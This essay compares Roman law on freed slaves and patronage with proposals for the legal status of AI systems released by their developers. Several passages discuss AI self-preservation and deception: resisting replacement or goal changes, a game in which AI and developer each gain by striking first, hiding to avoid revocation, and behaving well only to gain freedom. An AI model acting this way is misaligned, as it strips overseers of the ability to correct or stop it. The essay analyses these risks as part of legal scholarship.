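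Some ancient evidence supports Hopkins. In a passage that Giannella discusses, the historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus has the early Roman king Servius Tullius tell the nobles that slaves will serve more faithfully if they can hope for freedom and citizenship. Dionysius wrote the speech more than five hundred years after the king is supposed to have lived, so it is evidence of how people thought under Augustus. Slaves' payments also fit Hopkins's view, but the view applies less well to farm workers and miners, who had little prospect of freedom.

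The sociologist Orlando Patterson, in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), described manumission as an exchange of gifts. A slave could not buy his freedom with money that was already his master's, so the master gave him freedom and the slave gave gratitude and further service in return. This account matches Marcellus's reasoning and the jurists' use of the word *beneficium*. Koops's evidence of hard bargaining fits less well. He describes the cavalryman's release of Cronion as "the winding-up of a partnership" more than an act of benevolence. But master and slave could have bargained in private and still called the result a gift.

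### A sponsor or a trusted agent?

Other historians emphasize how the bond helped the freed person. Perry quotes Andrew Wallace-Hadrill, who describes a freedman's place in society as "mediated through his patron who continues as a sort of sponsor." Jane Gardner argues that a tie to a citizen family gave a former slave "some points of attachment" in his new society. Perry builds on their work and rejects the view that the rules existed mainly to keep former slaves down. He notes that by the late Republic many freed people were patrons themselves. This shows that freed people were not a single class beneath the patrons, though a freedman could still exploit his own former slaves while his patron exploited him.

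Slaves freed by a town had the whole community as their patron. According to *Freed persons in the Roman world* (2025), a review of a recent collection of essays, Franco Luciani finds that town slaves had no better chance of freedom than other slaves and may have been worse off afterward, because no individual patron could vouch for them. This supports the idea that a patron acted as a sponsor. In the same collection, Marc Kleijwegt studies three rich freedmen in second-century Italy whose towns praised them in unusually warm and original language. These men were clearly welcome, but we can't tell from three generous donors how towns treated poorer freedmen.

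Mouritsen argues that manumission "merely redefined" a relationship that both sides expected to continue. An owner freed a slave he trusted and went on guiding and employing him. Many freedmen worked as agents and managers, which supports this view, as does Pliny's plea for Sabinianus's freedman, which appealed to affection rather than law. Augustus's decision to let patrons prosecute freedmen is harder to reconcile with it, because it suggests that trust often failed. Mouritsen does not regard the system as humane. Most slaves had no control over whether their master would ever free them, and he thinks this must have been deeply demoralizing.

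### Cases that separate the explanations

The rules fit the idea of freedom as a gift better than the idea of the patron as a sponsor. The jurists reduced a patron's claims when he had given up nothing of his own or had only done what he was obliged to do. A slave who bought his freedom through a nominal buyer owed that buyer almost nothing, though he needed help in his new life as much as any other freedman. Someone who freed a slave because a trust required it could not demand labor. If the rules had been meant mainly to give every new citizen a sponsor, these freedmen should have had the same ties as others.

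The idea that freedom was a gift to be repaid does not explain why a patron's son could accuse his father's freedman or inherit from him, since the son had given the freedman nothing. Gardner's emphasis on the family is more convincing here, because these rights passed to the patron's descendants and not to outside heirs. But the freedman, though tied to the family, was not a full member of it. He could spend his life supporting and obeying his patron's children and still have no claim to inherit from them unless they named him in a will.

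## What does this suggest for AI systems freed from their makers?

Roman law had detailed rules for freedmen, who were no longer owned but still had duties to a former owner. No AI system has a comparable status today, and writers who apply Roman law to AI mostly borrow the rules on slaves, not freedmen. The rules on freedmen suggest that a developer's claims on a freed system should be limited in advance, and that the developer should not decide when those claims end. Several other Roman rules would not work for AI, mainly because software can be copied and does not die of old age.

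### What "freed" would mean

To free an AI system, a developer would have to give up both owning and directing it, without passing either power to someone else. Releasing a model does not free it. A company that sells access to a model still owns it and can switch it off. If it instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by its training), it loses control of the copies, but whoever runs a copy can direct it.

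*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes an AI agent's mandate from its ownership. A mandate lets the agent act for someone, and ownership includes the power to shut it down. An agent without a mandate pursues its own goals but still has an owner. Ferreira wants every agent to have an identifiable owner who can stop it, so even this "autonomous" agent is closer to a slave left to run a shop than to a freedman.

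In late 2026 the law still treats AI systems as property. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) surveys laws and proposals from several American states, the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, and finds almost universal agreement that AI systems are objects. Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for a robot called Sophia in 2017, but Chesterman dismisses this as a publicity stunt in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026).

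Responsibility for harm falls on people and companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a lawsuit that California filed in November 2026 against the developer OpenAI, rather than against its agents, after alleged cyberattacks involving those agents.

### What writers have borrowed from Rome

The Roman idea most often borrowed for AI is the peculium, a fund that a slave managed and that limited what creditors could claim from the master. Katz (2008), in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome*, proposed a register of software agents, each with an owner and a fund backed by an insurer or bank. If a registered agent with a $10,000 fund ordered goods for $15,000 and the bill went unpaid, the seller could recover only $10,000. The owner of an unregistered agent would probably owe the full amount. Katz would lift the limit for fraud and for dangerous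 goods that killed or injured someone.

The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo later developed the idea as a "digital peculium." Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, credit him but point out that the peculium was part of a larger system. Roman magistrates gradually introduced six kinds of claim that creditors could bring against a master. A master who had put a slave in charge of a shop, for example, was liable without limit for business within that appointment. By analogy, the owner of an AI system could be fully liable for the tasks the system was meant to perform.

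Heine and Quintavalla do not regard Roman law as a blueprint, because slaves were human beings and could do far more than the AI of 2023. AI has since narrowed the gap in ability, but the moral difference between slaves and AI systems remains.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the problem of a freed system. It imagines an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. For agents with a known owner, the paper suggests a digital peculium in the form of registered capital or insurance. For an ownerless agent, it would let a court act against the agent itself by seizing its money or stopping its software, much as maritime courts can seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. But such an agent has lost its owner by accident, without anyone deciding to free it or setting terms for its release.

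Few of these writers discuss manumission. Katz mentions that slaves often bought their freedom with the peculium, but adds in a note that software agents cannot "be set free" in the foreseeable future. Deibel's *Back to (for) the Future* (2021) examines how Roman law treated a slave as both a person and a thing, and notes that a victim could sue a slave for a wrong once the slave had been manumitted. Patronage seems to be missing from the debate.

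This is understandable, because companies already need to know who pays when an agent they own makes a costly mistake. But the peculium cannot settle what happens after release, since a freed system would have no master to sue.

Chesterman objects to building on the law of slavery at all. Legislators can already create a limited fund or a company for an AI system, and he thinks long-discarded slave laws are a poor argument for doing so. He also calls the comparison between emancipation and recognizing machines "powerful but perilous," because it may trivialize what enslaved people won and blur the difference between feeling and imitating feeling.

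Roman practice is not a reason to adopt a rule today, but it can show how owners behaved when the law let them profit from the people they had freed. This evidence is useful even if AI systems have no moral claim to freedom.

### Proposals for a status in between

*Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025) proposes five legal tiers for AI systems, based on their consciousness, self-awareness and capacity to act independently. A system is placed in the lowest tier it reaches on any of the three measures, so one that reached tier 5 on two and tier 4 on the third would be in tier 4.

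| Tier | What the system is like | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | No consciousness, self-awareness or agency | Property, with no protection of its own |
| 2. Agent | Acts on its own within set limits | Property; the owner's liability grows with the system's autonomy |
| 3. Sentient system | Basic consciousness | Property, with protection similar to an animal's |
| 4. Slave | Conscious and able to act independently | Property, but protected from being switched off |
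| 5. Second-class citizen | At least equal to an average adult human on all three measures | Free, with rights to own property and make contracts |

A system in the top tier could not vote or create offspring without the government's permission. The paper's reason is that AI could multiply much faster than people, who would fear being outnumbered and outvoted.

This resembles the position of Roman freedmen, who were free but barred from public office. But a Roman owner chose whom to free, whereas a system that passed these tests would have to be placed in the matching tier. Roman law also did not re-enslave freedmen for growing weak or forgetful, while a free system whose abilities declined could drop a tier and apparently become property again without having done anything wrong.

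In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue for giving AI systems legal freedoms because this would protect people. They consider future systems that are at least as capable as humans and whose goals only partly match their developer's. A company will want to replace a system that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent. The first system will want to prevent this, since it cannot pursue its goals if it is switched off or reprogrammed. Each side then has a reason to disable the other first.

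Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. Now suppose trade adds 2 to each side's result if both keep the peace. Each then gets 5, more than the 4 it would get by attacking alone. A side that expects to be attacked should still attack, so in this example trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

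Salib and Goldstein would therefore let such systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. They think a right not to be switched off would do less to prevent conflict, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI improved and because it would help the systems at people's expense. An ordinary contract can benefit both sides, and a court can enforce it, whereas Roman courts would not enforce a master's bare promise to free a slave.

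Blycha and colleagues would register every AI agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or organization. If an agent whose company had dissolved applied for a government service, the department's system would turn it away. If the responsible person withdrew an agent's authority, its credentials would become invalid, along with any it had passed on to other agents. An agent acting only for itself would have nobody to be registered to, so this design does not allow for a freed system.

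Leibo and colleagues doubt that requiring a responsible owner is enough, because owners die or hide behind shell companies. The register would shut an ownerless agent out of dealings with anyone who checked credentials, though it might not stop the agent from running. That is a strong safeguard if nearly everyone checks, but if many don't, the agent could keep dealing with them.

### Would a developer deserve anything in return?

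None of these proposals sets out what a freed system would owe its developer, so any lesson from the Roman rules on freedmen is an inference.

An AI system had no earlier freedom to lose, so its developer is more like a parent than a slave owner in this respect and would have a better case for calling freedom a favor.

A developer can shape what an AI system wants to a degree that no parent or slave owner could. If a company trained a system to feel grateful, or at least to say it was, that gratitude would not be evidence that the company had done it a favor.

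It is also uncertain whether an AI system could benefit from freedom. Chesterman finds no evidence of consciousness in any system to date. If a system has no experiences, the terms of its release matter only for their effects on people, and repaying the developer's costs is a reasonable aim. If it does have experiences, its work before release may already have repaid the developer, as a slave's thirty years of labor arguably repaid his master.

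### A limit on labor

A freedman owed his patron only the days of work he had promised after gaining his freedom. A developer could likewise free an AI system in return for a fixed amount of work, but days would be the wrong unit, because a system running as a thousand copies could do in one day what would take a freedman a thousand.

A sum of money would be a better limit. Suppose the developer asked for $60 million, and the system earned $5 million a month after paying for its computing power. If it handed over half its earnings, it would finish in two years. Four copies that each earned as much would finish in six months.

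If the developer were the only supplier of computing power, it could get around this limit by raising the price until the system had nothing left. A freed system would therefore need a fair price for computing power, or the right to buy it elsewhere, much as a freedman needed either food from his patron or time to earn a living.

Once freed, a freedman could refuse to repeat his promise to work for his former master. That right would give an AI system little protection, because a developer could train it to want to agree. A better model is Celsus's rule that a patron who could set the number of days of work had to set a fair number. A court could apply that test even if the system seemed willing.

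Augustus released freedmen with two children from the work they owed a former master. This rule should not be applied to AI systems, because if a copy counted as a child, a system could end its obligations in minutes by copying itself twice.

### Duties on both sides

A Roman patron who refused to feed a needy freedman lost his claim to the freedman's labor. Similarly, a developer that frees an AI system might have to supply security repairs and computing power for a time, or lose its claim to whatever the system still owes it.

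A developer would have good reason to provide support costing $1 million a year while the system still owed it $10 million. Once the system had paid in full, the developer would lose nothing by refusing, a weakness the Roman rule shared. To avoid this, the developer could pay for the promised support in advance and have an independent party hold the money.

A patron's claim on his freedman's estate is harder to adapt. Software has no natural lifespan, so the claim might never fall due. If being switched off counted as death, the developer would profit from switching the system off. An unlimited share of the system's earnings would also be a poor substitute, since Roman praetors found that kind of partnership too burdensome for freedmen. A fixed payment avoids the problems with both arrangements.

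The ban on accusing a patron or testifying against him would be dangerous if applied to AI. A freed system might know that its developer had hidden a safety problem the public needed to hear about. Roman law accepted the loss of such evidence to protect the patron's standing, but a modern law would have little reason to accept it when the harm could reach far beyond the system and its developer.

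### Freedom that a court can revoke

Later Roman emperors let courts re-enslave freedmen for offenses as minor as rudeness. If a developer could bring a freed system back under its control for disobedience, the system would hardly be free. Danger to other people is a better reason to revoke an AI system's freedom, and a court or regulator should judge whether that danger exists.

Choosing carefully whom to free, as some Roman senators advised owners to do, would be a weaker safeguard with AI. A Roman owner had years to judge a slave, and a bad choice mostly harmed a few people. A developer may have known a system for only a few months, and the system could repeat a harmful act in thousands of places at once.

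Revocation would also be harder to enforce. A magistrate could send a freedman to the mines, but Leibo and colleagues warn that an AI agent under sanctions could copy itself and obtain new credentials. A court order would have to cover the copies, although some might have done nothing wrong. It would also have to reach companies that supplied the agent with computing power or held its money.

The threat of revocation could itself be dangerous because, on Salib and Goldstein's reasoning, a system that expects to lose its freedom has a reason to resist or hide. Narrow grounds for revocation and a fair hearing would reduce that danger, and temporary suspension might too. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* notes that AI can be taken offline for a time without permanent harm, so a court could pause a system while it heard the case and restart it if the charge failed.

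### A lower status with a way out

Junian Latins had limited freedom and several routes to full citizenship. An AI system could have a similar probation, during which it could earn money and make contracts but not copy itself without permission. Probation might end after three years of monitored work without serious harm, the same time that Latins eventually had to serve in Rome's watch to become citizens.

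A developer that received part of a system's earnings during probation would have a motive to prolong it, just as a patron had a motive to delay citizenship for a freedman with Latin status. An independent body should therefore decide when probation ends.

Good behavior on probation would also be weaker evidence about an AI system than about a man in the watch. Salib and Goldstein point to tests in which existing systems resisted attempts to change their goals. A system that understood the rules might behave well for three years just to gain more freedom. The monitors would need evidence about its goals as well as its record. Some limits, such as the one on copying, might have to continue after probation.

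*Ethically Enslaving AI* calls its slave tier "a bridge, not a destination," but acknowledges that public resistance could prolong the transition. Latin status lasted more than five hundred years. A law creating a temporary status for AI could include an expiry date, so legislators would have to vote to keep it.
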